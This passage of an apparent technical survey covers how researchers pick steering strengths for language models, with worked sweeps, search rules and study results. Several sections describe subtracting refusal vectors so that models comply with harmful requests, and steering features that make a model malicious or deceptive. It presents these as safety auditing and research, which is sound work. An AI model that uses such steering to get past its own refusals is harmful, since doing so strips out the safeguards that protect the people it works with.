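Developers may also steer to undo a personality trait that fine-tuning introduced by accident. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes persona vectors, which suit this purpose. A persona vector is a difference of average activations for one trait, and software can extract it from a written description of the trait. Applying it with a negative α suppresses the trait. The usual procedure picks the layer with the strongest steering effect, regardless of side effects.

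Li and Kasneci also built their trait vectors from differences of averages, and chose layers by the strength of the effect in both directions. Their capability tests are therefore a reasonable indication of how much persona vectors might reduce capability, although the size of the losses could differ. At α = 1, Llama lost 5.6 to 6.8 points on GSM8K's school maths problems, from a baseline of 81.9%, but at most 2.2 points on MMLU's multiple-choice questions. The two Qwen models lost at most 1.7 points on GSM8K.

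Suppressing a trait sometimes reduced capability more than inducing it did. On TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, Qwen2.5 14B gained about one point at α = +1 with each of the three vectors and lost 3.7 to 9.5 points at α = −1. A developer who plans to use a negative strength should test capability at that strength.

Correcting the vectors for safety did not restore these abilities. With the corrected vectors, Llama still lost 6.2 to 7.2 points on GSM8K at α = 1, about the same as before, so the damage to arithmetic evidently came from a different direction than the one that weakened refusal.

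Other ways of building a vector can reduce capability more. In their over-refusal study, Goyal and Daumé III found that a vector trained directly to make compliant answers more likely cut Qwen2.5 7B's MMLU accuracy from 62% to 33%.

### Summaries with invented facts

Strong steering can also make a model misreport a text in its prompt. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) steered the topic, sentiment, toxicity and readability of summaries written by thirteen models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. The models summarised chats, news articles and scientific papers.

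Llama 3.2 1B summarised a news article about the airline Finnair after flight MH17 was shot down over Ukraine. Without steering, the model wrote that Finnair had been criticised and had to retract a claim that it avoided Ukrainian airspace. When steered towards positive sentiment at a strength of 1.5, it wrote that Finnair had been praised for reassuring its passengers. A coherence judge that never saw the article could easily have passed the steered summary.

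Braun and colleagues had a judge model score 250 summaries at each steering strength from 0 to 1. The first sign of damage was invented details that fit the steered property. At higher strengths, the summaries repeated words linked to that property. Sentiment steering produced more invented details than readability steering. The table shows some of the results for readability.

| Strength | Simplicity | Faithfulness to the source | Fluency |
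|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.06 | 0.68 | 0.38 |
| −1 | 0.17 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| 1.5 | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.45 |

A strength of 0.5 gave the full gain in simplicity. Raising it to 1.5 made the summaries no simpler but lowered faithfulness by 0.07 and fluency by 0.30. For more complex language, −1 worked well, while −2 added a little more complexity but reduced quality much more.

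Braun and colleagues found that steering one of the four properties had little effect on the others while the text remained intact. This does not conflict with the SteeringSafety results, because Braun and colleagues did not measure refusal, flattery or moral judgement. The one exception was that steering towards toxicity made summaries more negative, while steering towards negativity did not make them toxic. A simple explanation is that toxic text is usually negative, but negative text is often not toxic. Overlap between the steering directions cannot explain the asymmetry alone, since the cosine between two vectors is the same in either order.

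Prompting did much less damage than steering and hardly affected quality. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average sentiment of Llama 3.2 1B's summaries was −0.08 with a neutral prompt and 0.27 when the prompt asked for an optimistic summary. Steering gave 0.20 at a strength of 1 and 0.79 at a strength of 2. In larger models, prompting also controlled the text about as well as steering did, so a developer using a large model should try a prompt first.

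Combining steering with prompting gave the strongest control. With an encouraging prompt, Gemma 3 12B reached a sentiment of about 0.5 at a steering strength of 0.5, but it needed a strength of about 1.5 without the prompt. The combination also did more damage at strengths above 1.

In Llama 3.2 3B, moderate steering towards toxicity produced much more toxic text only when the prompt also asked for it. A strength that looks safe with neutral prompts may therefore be unsafe when users ask for the unwanted behaviour, so the calibration set should include such requests.

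## Rules for choosing an operating point

A sweep over strengths gives a developer several curves to compare, including the rates at which the model refuses harmful requests, refuses harmless ones and gives incoherent answers. To choose an operating point from these curves, the developer needs a criterion for which strength is best and a search method that determines which strengths to try. Researchers often describe the two together as "tuning the coefficient", which makes it hard to tell whether two papers use different criteria or only different search methods.

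### Three criteria and three choices

Let B(α) be the rate of the target behaviour at strength α, I(α) the share of incoherent answers and S(α) the rate of a side effect, such as over-refusal. One criterion is to get as much of the behaviour as possible within fixed limits:

maximise B(α), subject to I(α) ≤ i and S(α) ≤ s

A second criterion chooses the strength α with the highest weighted score, B(α) − w₁I(α) − w₂S(α), where I measures incoherence and S measures side effects. A third chooses the smallest strength at which B(α) reaches a safety target b, usually with the same limits on incoherence and side effects.

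These criteria can lead to different choices from the same data. The figures below are invented for the refusal example. In the weighted score, incoherence and over-refusal each have a weight of 1.

| Strength | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Incoherent answers | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 3% | 0% | 57 |
| 1 | 81% | 4% | 0% | 77 |
| 2 | 90% | 6% | 1% | 83 |
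| 3 | 94% | 9% | 4% | 81 |
| 4 | 88% | 14% | 9% | 65 |
| 5 | 70% | 20% | 28% | 22 |

Suppose the developer allows at most 10% over-refusal and 5% incoherence. Strengths 0 to 3 meet both limits, and of these, the model refuses the largest share of harmful requests at 3. The weighted score is highest at 2. If the developer only needs the model to refuse 80% of harmful requests, a strength of 1 is enough.

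Fixed limits suit requirements that the developer can't trade away, such as a promise to customers about over-refusal, but the best permitted strength is often close to a limit. At strength 3, over-refusal is only one percentage point below its limit, so a slightly different mix of users could push it over.

A weighted score avoids abrupt limits, but the developer has to decide how many mistaken refusals one correct refusal is worth. Halving both weights in the example moves the choice from 2 to 3, and quadrupling them moves it to 1. A large enough gain in refusals can also outweigh any amount of incoherent text. The harmonic mean used in the Eiffel Tower sweep doesn't impose a limit either.

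Choosing the smallest strength that meets the target keeps side effects low if they grow with strength, but it leaves little margin on the behaviour itself. If the 81% at strength 1 came from 100 harmful requests, the true rate could be as low as 72%, well below the target. A developer who uses this rule should therefore require the lower end of the confidence interval to meet the target, which here would mean using a higher strength or more test prompts.

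### OpenAI's limit of 10% incoherence

OpenAI used a limit on incoherence in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, its 2025 study of why a model trained on bad advice in one field, such as car maintenance, starts giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's activations and looked for features that caused the change. They picked the strength for each feature in two stages:

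1. They took the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most after training on bad advice, and steered the original GPT-4o with each one at a strength of 0.4.
2. They kept the 40 features that produced the most misaligned answers and tested each at 15 strengths, from 0.05 to 0.75 in steps of 0.05. For each feature, they used the highest strength at which at most 10% of answers were incoherent.

Strengths are given relative to the typical size of activations at the steered layer, measured on ordinary instructions. The researchers chose 0.4 for the first stage because, in their experience, it usually produced an interesting behaviour while the model stayed coherent. The two stages needed about 1,600 combinations of feature and strength, compared with 15,000 for a full sweep of all 1,000 features. This saving relies on 0.4 being informative for every feature, and a feature that needed 0.7 to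 have any effect could have been dropped in the first stage.

To suppress misalignment in the models trained on bad advice, the researchers ran the same sweep with negative strengths, from −0.05 to −0.75, and chose the most negative one that met the limit.

This rule picks the largest strength within the incoherence limit, which produces the most of the target behaviour only if the behaviour keeps increasing up to that limit. In the invented table, the largest strength with at most 10% incoherence is 4, but the model refuses fewer harmful requests and more harmless ones at 4 than at 3. The rule suits OpenAI's purpose of finding out which features can make a model malicious when steered as strongly as its coherence allows. A developer choosing a setting for a product would also need limits on side effects, and probably a much lower limit on incoherence.

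The meaning of 10% also depends on the judge, whose instructions define an incoherent answer as one that is, to a significant extent, not a coherent piece of text, and allow one or two mistakes. The study also counts satirical or absurd answers as incoherent. The same researchers accepted at most 5% incoherence, and at most 15% by a looser definition, when choosing between checkpoints of models trained by reinforcement learning. The 10% limit is therefore a working convention, and a developer who copies it should also copy the judge's instructions.

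Sampling error can also let a strength pass when its true rate of incoherence is over the limit. The study's main test of misalignment has 44 prompts. With one answer to each, four incoherent answers would give a rate of 9.1%, which is within the limit, although the true rate could be as high as 22%. Choosing the highest strength that passes makes this worse, because a strength whose true rate is slightly over the limit gets chosen whenever it passes by luck. The developer can correct for this by remeasuring incoherence at the chosen strength on prompts outside the calibration set.

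Finally, the study's misalignment scores leave out incoherent answers, which the researchers replaced by sampling again. With incoherent answers limited to 10%, this can't distort the scores much. For example, if 27% of all answers are misaligned and 10% are incoherent, 30% of the coherent answers are misaligned.

### Limits on loss, perplexity and repetition

A judge model has to read every answer, so some researchers instead limit a measure of damage that takes less compute. Taimeskhanov and colleagues include a limit on cross-entropy in their two-step strategy. A developer can find the strengths that keep cross-entropy on ordinary text below the limit, then compare the target behaviour only at those strengths.

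The quadratic approximation from their theory gives a first estimate of where that range ends. If the loss may rise by at most ε, the largest permitted strength is about

α = √(2ε / Var(M))

In the earlier example with three opening words, Var(M) was 0.5275. For a limit of ε = 0.1, the formula gives a strength of 0.62, but the loss at that strength rises by 0.13, which is over the limit. The exact calculation gives 0.55, and at that strength the model opens with a refusal 40% of the time, up from 20%. The developer should therefore treat the formula's answer as a place to start measuring.

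Prompts respond differently to the same steering strength α, so Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest adapting it to each prompt. A fixed operating point is a compromise that works less well the more the prompts differ.

Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip Per Token*, look for a bend in the quality curves instead of setting a numerical limit. They steered Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B to write less toxic text, or to express fear or sadness. As they increased the strength, the effect on behaviour levelled off. Perplexity stayed stable at first, then rose sharply along with the share of repeated three- and four-token sequences. For each task, they chose the strength that gave the strongest effect just below that rise. With vectors of length one, this was 2 to 2.5 in Llama and 30 to 35 in Gemma.

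This rule adapts to each model without a preset limit, which is useful because normal perplexity differs between models and kinds of text. But two people may place the bend at different strengths, especially on a coarse grid. There may also be no clear bend if quality falls steadily, as it did for many behaviours in Bas and Novak's sweep. Text generated just below the bend isn't necessarily good enough for a product. A developer could make the rule reproducible by defining the bend in advance, for example as the first strength at which perplexity is 20% higher than without steering.

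The chosen strength also belongs to the complete set-up. Eshraghi and colleagues combined steering with three safeguards:

- They rescaled each steered activation to its original length.
- They kept its component along the steering vector within a fixed range.
- They made the model less likely to reuse words it had already written.

In a test on Gemma, these safeguards cut perplexity from about 82 to 30 and repetition to about a third. Copying the strength of 35 without them would produce considerably worse text.

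The number of steered tokens also matters. In their main experiments, Eshraghi and colleagues kept the strength fixed and steered each token with probability p. For Gemma, lowering p from 0.9 to 0.5 kept 90% of the reduction in toxicity but only 43% of the gain in fear. In a separate test on fear, they searched for the best strength at each value of p and found that it tended to be higher when p was lower. A developer who steers half the tokens should therefore repeat the strength sweep, since a strength calibrated while steering every token is probably too low.

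### Comparing methods at equal coherence

To compare steering methods, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, find the strength at which each method's average coherence equals a common target, then compare how strongly the model expresses the trait at those strengths. This avoids two problems. Comparing methods at the same α is not very informative, because one may push harder than the other. Comparing each at its strongest effect can favour the method that damages the text more.

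They find that strength by repeatedly halving an interval, a procedure known as binary search:

1. Set the lower end of the interval to 0 and the upper end to 10.
2. Steer at the midpoint and measure the average coherence of the answers.
3. Stop if the interval is narrower than 0.01 or the search has used its allotted number of steps.
4. If coherence is above the target, move the lower end to the midpoint. Otherwise, move the upper end there.
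5. Return to step 2.

Each round of the search halves the interval of possible strengths, so ten rounds reduce it from 10 to just under 0.01. Including the final measurement, the search tests 11 strengths, whereas a grid with the same spacing would test about 1,000. In Heyman and Vandeputte's tests of personality traits, each measurement used 200 answers, ten to each of 20 questions.

Suppose the target coherence is 80 and the average at a strength of 5 is 12. The upper end of the search range moves to 5. At 2.5, coherence is 55, so the upper end moves again. At 1.25, it is 91, so the lower end moves up. The next midpoint, 1.875, gives 78, and the next, 1.5625, gives 86. The right strength now lies between 1.5625 and 1.875.

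After the search, Heyman and Vandeputte interpolate between the trait scores at the measured coherence levels immediately above and below the target. If the search above stopped with trait scores of 60 at a coherence of 86 and 72 at a coherence of 78, the target of 80 would be three-quarters of the way from 86 to 78, so the estimated trait score would be 60 + 0.75 × 12 = 69.

The search can settle on the wrong crossing if coherence crosses the target more than once as strength rises. It uses no information about the trait until the end. This makes the comparison fairer, because the researchers can't favour a method by picking the strength that suits it best.

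Comparing methods at equal coherence still requires choosing a coherence level. Heyman and Vandeputte used two levels, a score of 80 and the model's average coherence when prompted to show the trait. The table gives their results for three ways of building a constant steering vector for Qwen2.5 7B. Each number is a trait score out of 100, averaged over evil, sycophancy and hallucination.

| How the vector was built | Trait score at coherence 80 | Trait score at prompting's coherence |
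|---|---|---|
| Difference of average activations | 74.8 | 34.8 |
| Trained to reproduce the activations of a prompted model | 73.5 | 50.5 |
| Trained to make a prompted model's answers more likely | 70.9 | 52.3 |

The vectors' order reverses between the two columns, though the differences in the first are small enough to be noise. In the second, the difference-of-averages vector is clearly worst. A developer with strict requirements for text quality would reject it, but would have no reason to if they saw only the comparison at 80. Prompting scored 71.6, so it did better than all three vectors at its own level of coherence.

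### Predicting success from the first tokens

Most of the work in a search is generating complete answers and having a judge evaluate them. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's activations during the first few tokens predict how the steered answer will turn out.

The ASTEER dataset contains 1.4 million steered answers, covering 150 concepts, 50 prompts, three models with 1.7 to 3 billion parameters, and two kinds of steering vector, one tested at 45 strengths and the other at 18. A judge model labelled each answer as under-steered if the concept was missing, over-steered if it no longer made sense as a reply, and successful if it was coherent and contained the concept. On a sample of 600 answers, its labels agreed well with human annotators' labels (Cohen's kappa of 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement).

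Averaged over all strengths, only 11 to 23% of answers were successes, depending on the model and the type of vector. The range of strengths that worked varied greatly between concepts and less between prompts. Low-level features of the text, such as emojis or capital letters, were harder to steer than a persona or a habit such as asking clarifying questions.

Fan and colleagues then trained a predictor, SteerBoost. It works as follows:

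1. The steered model writes the first few tokens of its answer.
2. The unsteered model processes the same tokens in a single pass, so that any difference in activations comes from the steering.
3. The program measures how far and in what direction the activations moved, at several layers and at tokens 1, 2, 4 and 6.
4. A classifier made of many small decision trees estimates the probability of each of the three outcomes.

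The first two tokens provided more than three-quarters of the predictive information. The direction in which the activations moved mattered more than how far they moved. On concepts absent from its training data, the classifier had a macro-F1 score of about 0.72 out of 1 for vectors built from differences of averages. This score weights the three outcomes equally. The classifier recognised 87 to 93% of over-steered answers but mistook 20 to 37% of successes for under-steering. SteerBoost is therefore better at ruling out excessive strengths than at finding the weakest strength that works.

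The program ranks all candidate strengths by their predicted probability of success, then generates complete answers for up to 20 of them in that order, stopping at the first success. For vectors built from differences of averages, this found a working strength about 98% as often as trying every strength, with about 11% as many generated tokens.

SteerBoost's claimed 89% saving depends heavily on the baseline. A simpler search uses no predictor and raises the strength from the lowest value until an answer succeeds. SteerBoost needed about 40% as many tokens as that search, a saving of about 60%. It also needs a predictor trained on a large set of labelled answers, which is worth the effort for a developer who calibrates many concepts on the same model but hardly worth it for one who needs a single refusal vector.

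The search also solves a narrower problem than the one facing the developer in the refusal example. It finds a strength for one prompt and one concept, whereas a fixed operating point has to work for all prompts. It stops at the first success without looking for the best one. Success is judged only on the concept and coherence, not on over-refusal or jailbreaks. Each extra attempt also gives the judge another chance to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly accepted 2% of failed answers, and its mistakes were independent, 20 attempts at an impossible prompt would produce a "success" 33% of the time.

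A developer can avoid most of these limitations by using early predictions only to rule out steering strengths. In the refusal example, the developer would run the predictor on a varied set of prompts, drop the strengths at which it predicts many over-steered answers, and test the rest in full against all the limits.

### Using activation geometry to budget the search

Choosing the layer as well as the strength makes the search much larger. With 80 layers and ten strengths, there are 800 combinations. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (Robertson, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents GRACE, a framework that reduces that number using statistics that require no steering.

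For each concept, they collected pairs of prompts that called for opposite behaviour, combined them with 100 questions, and recorded the difference in activations for each pair at every layer. Their main statistic is alignment, the average cosine similarity between these differences at the last token of the prompt. Alignment is 1 if all the differences point the same way and close to 0 if they point in unrelated directions. A layer with high alignment has a more consistent direction for the concept, so it is a better place to look for a useful steering vector.

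Robertson and colleagues tested this on 20 concepts in Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. They used an automatic search that picks each new combination of layer and strength based on earlier results. One version could use any layer, and the other could use only the 15 layers with the highest alignment.

*When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* reports that, with the restriction, reaching 95% of the best score found took an average of 8.2 trials instead of 13.7, about 40% fewer. The final score changed by only 0.16 on average and improved in 58% of runs. The reduction in trials was slightly larger in the 70-billion-parameter model, at 42.7%.

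These savings come entirely from trying fewer layers. The search over strengths is the same in both versions, so a developer who has already fixed the layer saves nothing. The number of trials also varied widely between concepts, with standard deviations of 10.7 and 8.0, so the average is a poor guide to how many trials any one vector will need. The best score is known only after a search ends, so a developer can use the number of trials needed to reach 95% of it to compare searches, but not to decide when to stop one.

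Alignment is an imperfect guide even for choosing layers. In Gemma 3 27B, its correlation with steering performance was 0.33, so it accounts for about 11% of the variation. That is enough to exclude poor layers when drawing up a list of 15, but not to pick the best one. For some concepts, alignment in the prompt and alignment in the answer peak at different depths. Robertson and colleagues detect these cases in advance and widen the search.

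A second statistic, granularity, indicates whether a single vector can work well at all. It compares two kinds of agreement:

granularity = agreement between different prompts for the same question / overall alignment

If agreement for the same question is 0.6 and overall alignment is 0.5, granularity is 1.2, and one direction represents the concept fairly well. If agreement stays at 0.6 but overall alignment is only 0.2, granularity is 3. The direction is then consistent within each question but changes between questions, so no single vector fits them all well. Higher granularity correlated moderately with more trials (0.44) and with a lower best score (−0.46). Granularity takes little compute to calculate, and a high value for a refusal vector gives a developer some warning that more searching may not help much.

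The developer can correct other problems that come from how the vector was built. Scaling every difference to length one prevents a few pairs with very large differences from dominating the average. If the differences form separate groups, as they did for hallucination, averaging within a group gives a better vector than averaging over all the differences. With these corrections and the restricted search, Robertson and colleagues found a stronger intervention than the standard search did in 50 of 60 combinations of model and concept, and never a weaker one.

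### Choosing a strength in a safety audit

Developers also steer models to examine them, as OpenAI did when it looked for features that make GPT-4o malicious. In an audit, they want to learn whether a particular direction causes a behaviour, so the strength has to be high enough to reveal an effect but low enough that general disruption doesn't explain it. Random vectors again serve as the control.

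A random-vector control can mislead if the auditor tunes the strength only for the vector being tested. Suppose an auditor tests a "deception" vector at 15 strengths, picks the strength that produces the most deceptive answers, and then tests a random vector only at that strength. The deception vector has had 15 chances to score high by luck, while the random vector has had one. The auditor can avoid this by running the same search for each random vector or by choosing the strength based only on coherence.

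OpenAI's 10% limit is a rule of the second kind, since the choice of strength for each feature did not depend on misalignment. However, the researchers kept the features with the strongest effects on misalignment. Their test for causal relevance partly offsets this, because a feature passed only if adding it made the original model more misaligned and subtracting it made the badly trained models less misaligned. General disruption would be unlikely to produce both results.

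An auditor comparing a deception vector with a random one must also decide whether to match them on strength or on coherence. If the deception vector reaches 10% incoherence at a relative strength of 0.4 and the random one only at 0.7, then at 0.4 the random vector still disturbs the model little. Matching them on coherence, which the interval-halving search makes easy, is a harder test of the claim that the deception vector has a specific effect. Reporting both comparisons shows how much the result depends on this choice.

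For its persona-feature study, OpenAI disclosed the strengths it tried, their unit, the limit and the judge's instructions. Its description of the sweep does not give the number of answers behind each incoherence rate or mention separate prompts for choosing the strength. Anthropic also reported the strength it used in its study of emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Both are research papers about commercial models, and neither shows how either company chooses strengths when it steers a new model for its system card, the safety report published with a release. To interpret a steering result in a system card, a reader would need the strengths tried, the criterion for choosing one, the coherence at the chosen strength and the results for random vectors.

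## Searches that stop too early

A simple way to find an operating point is to raise the strength step by step and stop at the first failure. In the refusal example, suppose an answer fails if it is incoherent or refuses a harmless request, and the developer allows at most 10% failures. They test strengths of 1, 2, 3 and so on, stop when more than 10% of answers fail, and use the last strength that passed. This rule saves compute, and it is sensible if four premises hold:

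- Quality falls steadily with strength, so every strength above a failing one also fails.
- The acceptable strengths form a single interval that starts at zero.
- The measurement is reliable, so a failed test means that the model really does exceed the limit.
- The tested range is wide enough to include the strengths at which steering works.

The second premise can fail even when coherence falls steadily, because the limits also cover side effects such as over-refusal. If over-refusal is 4% at a strength of 1, 12% at 2 and 6% at 3, then strengths 1 and 3 pass but 2 fails.

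A search that stops too early can cause three kinds of error. The developer may settle for a weak setting when a higher one would work better. They may also conclude that steering does not work, because the search ended before the vector had any effect. An auditor who steers a model away from refusal, to test how easily its refusals can be overcome, may wrongly report that the model is robust.

### Evidence for a single safe interval

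On average, quality falls steadily as strength increases. When Fan and colleagues combined all their concepts and prompts, the share of over-steered answers rose steadily in all three models and with both kinds of vector. But some individual concepts went from under-steered to over-steered within a narrow range of strengths, while others changed gradually.

*Alleviating Hallucination in Reasoning Tasks with Training-Free Uncertainty-Guided Steering* (2026) steered Llama 3.2 1B on GSM8K and a test of common-sense reasoning, and found a similarly smooth curve for accuracy. Accuracy rose with strength, stayed above the unsteered level over a broad range and began to fall at 0.5. The paper tested only six strengths, from 0 to 0.5 in steps of 0.1, so it would have missed a sharp dip between two of them.

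Some methods assume that a vector's useful strengths form a single interval. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) searches for each vector's best steering range and rescales it to run from −1 to 1. If the range is −0.8 to 1.3, a setting of 1 applies a strength of 1.3. This makes settings comparable between vectors, but the search considers only single intervals that contain zero. If a vector had two separate useful ranges, the method would have to leave one out or include the bad strengths between them.

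Direct reports of a steering search that stopped too early are hard to find, partly because such a search produces no results for the strengths it didn't reach. The nearest case is Yap's tool-use vector, which did worse than no steering at a strength of 2 but better than no steering at 3. Yap tested both strengths, so the poor result at 2 did not end the search. The case against stopping at the first failure therefore rests on the shapes of measured curves and on calculation. This evidence shows how a search can go wrong, but not how often it does.

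### A second interval that halving misses

Interval halving, which Heyman and Vandeputte use to match steering methods on coherence, also depends on these premises. Suppose for now that every measurement is exact, that only strengths from 0 to 1 and from 3 to 4 are within the developer's limits, and that the search starts with the interval from 0 to 10.

| Strength tested | Result | Interval still under search |
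|---|---|---|
| 5 | fail | 0 to 5 |
| 2.5 | fail | 0 to 2.5 |
| 1.25 | fail | 0 to 1.25 |
| 0.625 | pass | 0.625 to 1.25 |
| 0.9375 | pass | 0.9375 to 1.25 |

After ten tests, the interval runs from 0.996 to 1.006, and the developer sets the strength just below 1. The second test failed at 2.5, so the search discarded all higher strengths, including the range from 3 to 4. The later tests only locate the edge of the lower range more precisely. If the model refuses 70% of harmful requests at a strength of 1 and 90% at 3.5, the developer has lost 20 percentage points of refusals without any sign that something is wrong.

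The answer also depends on the starting interval. With an interval from 0 to 7, the first test is at 3.5, which passes, and the search ends just below 4. That setting is acceptable, but the developer may assume that all lower strengths are safe too. If they later reduce the strength to 2 as a precaution, they will break the limits.

Searching downwards avoids the first of these problems. *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) starts at a strength of 15 and lowers it one step at a time until the output stops repeating itself. It does this separately for each validation sample, then uses the average strength. In the example above, a downward search from 10 in steps of one would stop at 4.

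Averaging the strengths at which samples stop can go wrong when the acceptable range has a gap. If half the samples stop at 4 and half at 1, the average is 2.5, which may suit none of them. A downward search can also stop too early, at too high a strength. Suppose 80% of outputs repeat at every strength from 15 down to 11, and the outputs are independent. Each sample then has five chances to pass by luck, so about 67% will stop above 10.

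### False stops from noise

Even if the safe range is a single interval, a search can stop early by chance. Suppose the developer generates 20 outputs at each strength and stops if more than 10% fail, which means three or more. If the true failure rate is 5%, the chance of a false stop at one strength is

1 − (0.95²⁰ + 20 × 0.05 × 0.95¹⁹ + 190 × 0.05² × 0.95¹⁸) ≈ 0.075

The terms in brackets are the chances of zero, one and two failures. A true failure rate of 5% at all eight strengths in a sweep would be well within the limit. But if the outputs are independent, the chance that a false stop ends the search early is 1 − 0.9245⁸, or about 47%.

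If the vector has no visible effect below a strength of 5, a false stop at any of the first four strengths will make it look useless. The chance of this is about 27%.

With 200 outputs, a false stop requires at least 21 failures, and its chance falls to about 0.12% per strength and 0.9% across all eight. The larger sample also makes a bad strength less likely to pass. A strength with a true failure rate of 15% passes 40% of the time with 20 outputs and 2.5% of the time with 200.

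The 47% figure would be lower if the developer used the same 20 prompts at every strength, because the same difficult prompts would tend to fail each time. But an unlucky choice of prompts would then affect the whole sweep, and repeating the sweep could reveal the problem only if the developer used new prompts.

### Effects beyond the largest strength tried

A search can also end because the developer has no more strengths to test. If the vector has had no effect by then, the developer knows only that any effect would need a higher strength. Statisticians call such a result right-censored. The usual example is a medical study that ends while some patients are still alive, so the researchers know only that those patients survived past the end of the study.

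*Look Before You Steer* applies this idea to steering with sparse-autoencoder features. For each feature, it finds the smallest coefficient, out of 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2, 3, 5, 10 and 20, that raises the refusal rate by at least 10 percentage points on 100 prompts. If none of them does, it records the feature as censored. In Llama 3.1 8B, none of the 300 features was censored. In Gemma 2 9B, 3% were censored at layer 20 and 46% at layer 36.

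Leaving out the censored features makes the two Gemma layers look similar. Among features that reached the threshold, the average coefficient was 4.25 at layer 20 and 4.83 at layer 36. If every censored feature needs a coefficient of at least 20, the averages over all features are at least 4.7 at layer 20 and 11.8 at layer 36, which suggests that steering takes much larger coefficients at layer 36.

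The authors checked whether the censored features at layer 36 had any effect. At a coefficient of −20, refusal rates dropped substantially, so they conclude that the features do affect refusal but need stronger steering than the grid allowed. The evidence for this is incomplete, because it shows only that negative steering reduces refusal. Positive steering might not raise refusal by 10 points at any strength.

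The search may also have missed features that reached the threshold inside the tested range. The grid jumps from 5 to 10 and from 10 to 20, so a feature whose effect peaks at 7 and fades by 10 would count as censored. The way refusals were detected could also hide an effect. The study searched for phrases such as "I cannot", which found only 46 of 80 refusals in a check of 160 outputs. If this method misses the same proportion at every strength, refusals must rise by about 17 points before the measured increase reaches 10 points.

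The number of censored features also depends on how large an effect the researchers require. In Gemma 2 2B with a dictionary of 65,000 features, 3% of the features tested were censored when they required an effect of 5 points. For the same features, the figure rose to 11% at 10 points and 30% at 20 points. A report that a vector "does not work" should therefore give the largest strength tested, the size of effect required and the method used to detect it.

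Failure across a wide search is much stronger evidence that a behaviour cannot be steered than failure at one layer. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) cites a study by Tan and colleagues in which many behaviours could not be steered even after a sweep over all layers and strengths, and some moved in the wrong direction. But any sweep over strengths has to end somewhere, and the right range varies widely. In two of Fan and colleagues' three models, vectors taken from a trained classifier needed strengths about 20 times as large as those built from differences of averages. A developer who reused the range from one kind of vector for the other could easily miss the effect.

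### Testing past the first success or breakdown

In *Genesis Steering*, Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues (2026) tested steering strengths well beyond the point where many searches would stop. They built refusal vectors from several safety datasets, then subtracted them to make models comply with harmful requests or added them to make models refuse harmless ones. One of the models was Tülu 3 8B, whose fine-tuning data are public.

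They steered every prompt at strengths up to 12 for harmful requests and up to 8 for harmless ones, in steps of 0.5. A prompt "flips" if some strength produces the intended behaviour without making the response degenerate. For each prompt, they first increased the strength until the first flip or degenerate response. They then ran the remaining higher strengths to obtain complete curves for comparison.

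The table shows some of their results for Tülu on 100 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark. The pooled vector combines examples from all the datasets, and the PKU vector uses only one, PKU-SafeRLHF. Without steering, the model complied with 3% of the requests.

| Strength subtracted | Pooled vector: complied | Pooled vector: degenerate | PKU vector: complied | PKU vector: degenerate | Random vector: complied | Random vector: degenerate |
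|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 0% | 9% | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| 4 | 38% | 1% | 27% | 1% | 5% | 0% |
| 6 | 79% | 0% | 48% | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| 8 | 91% | 27% | 72% | 3% | 4% | 0% |
| 10 | 62% | 78% | 72% | 36% | 5% | 0% |
| 12 | 26% | 100% | 25% | 93% | 5% | 34% |

An auditor who stopped at a strength of 2 would see compliance rise only from 3% to 10% and might call the model's refusals robust. At a strength of 6, the pooled vector made the model comply with 79% of the requests, and none of the responses was degenerate.

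Ending both sweeps at the same strength can also make one vector look much weaker than it is. At strength 6, the pooled vector is 31 points ahead of the PKU vector. Choosing the best strength in the table for each vector, with at most 10% degenerate responses, keeps the pooled vector at 6 but moves the PKU vector up to 8, which shrinks the gap to 7 points.

For these two vectors, stopping at the first failure would have made little difference. Degeneration rises steeply once it passes 10%, and the tests at higher strengths confirmed that there is no second acceptable range. Those tests also showed that degenerate responses are not necessarily harmless. At a strength of 12, every response with the pooled vector was degenerate, but the judge labelled 26% as compliance. The judge was instructed to count any response that begins to fulfil the request, so some of these may contain usable help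 before the text starts to loop.

Counting a prompt as flipped if any strength works overstates what a developer can achieve with a fixed setting. With the pooled vector, 95% of eligible prompts in two sets of harmful requests flipped at some strength, but no single strength in the table gives more than 79% compliance while keeping degenerate responses rare. Some of these flips may not be specific to the pooled vector. A random vector flipped about 12% of the prompts on the same measure, although compliance with HarmBench requests under that vector was at most 5% at each strength in the table.

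Bodin and colleagues report the share of prompts that flipped, the share lost to degeneration and the typical strength of the first flip. None of these measures counts the prompts that flipped cleanly only after an earlier degenerate response. That count would show most directly how many clean flips a search misses by stopping at the first degenerate response.

### How to search without stopping early

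A developer can avoid missing a separate safe range by scanning all the strengths coarsely before refining. If strengths from 0 to 1 and from 3 to 4 are safe, testing each whole number from 0 to 10 finds both ranges in 11 tests. Halving the intervals from 1 to 2, 2 to 3, and 4 to 5 three times each then locates the three boundaries to within 0.125, which takes nine more tests. The total of 20 is twice as many as the original halving search, which located one boundary to within 0.01 but missed the better range.

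A scan can miss a range of working strengths only if that range is narrower than the spacing between tested strengths. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* reports that some concepts have narrow peaks, where a small change in layer or coefficient makes the result much worse. A coarse scan that finds no working strength is therefore weaker evidence that none exists for such a concept than for one with a broad plateau.

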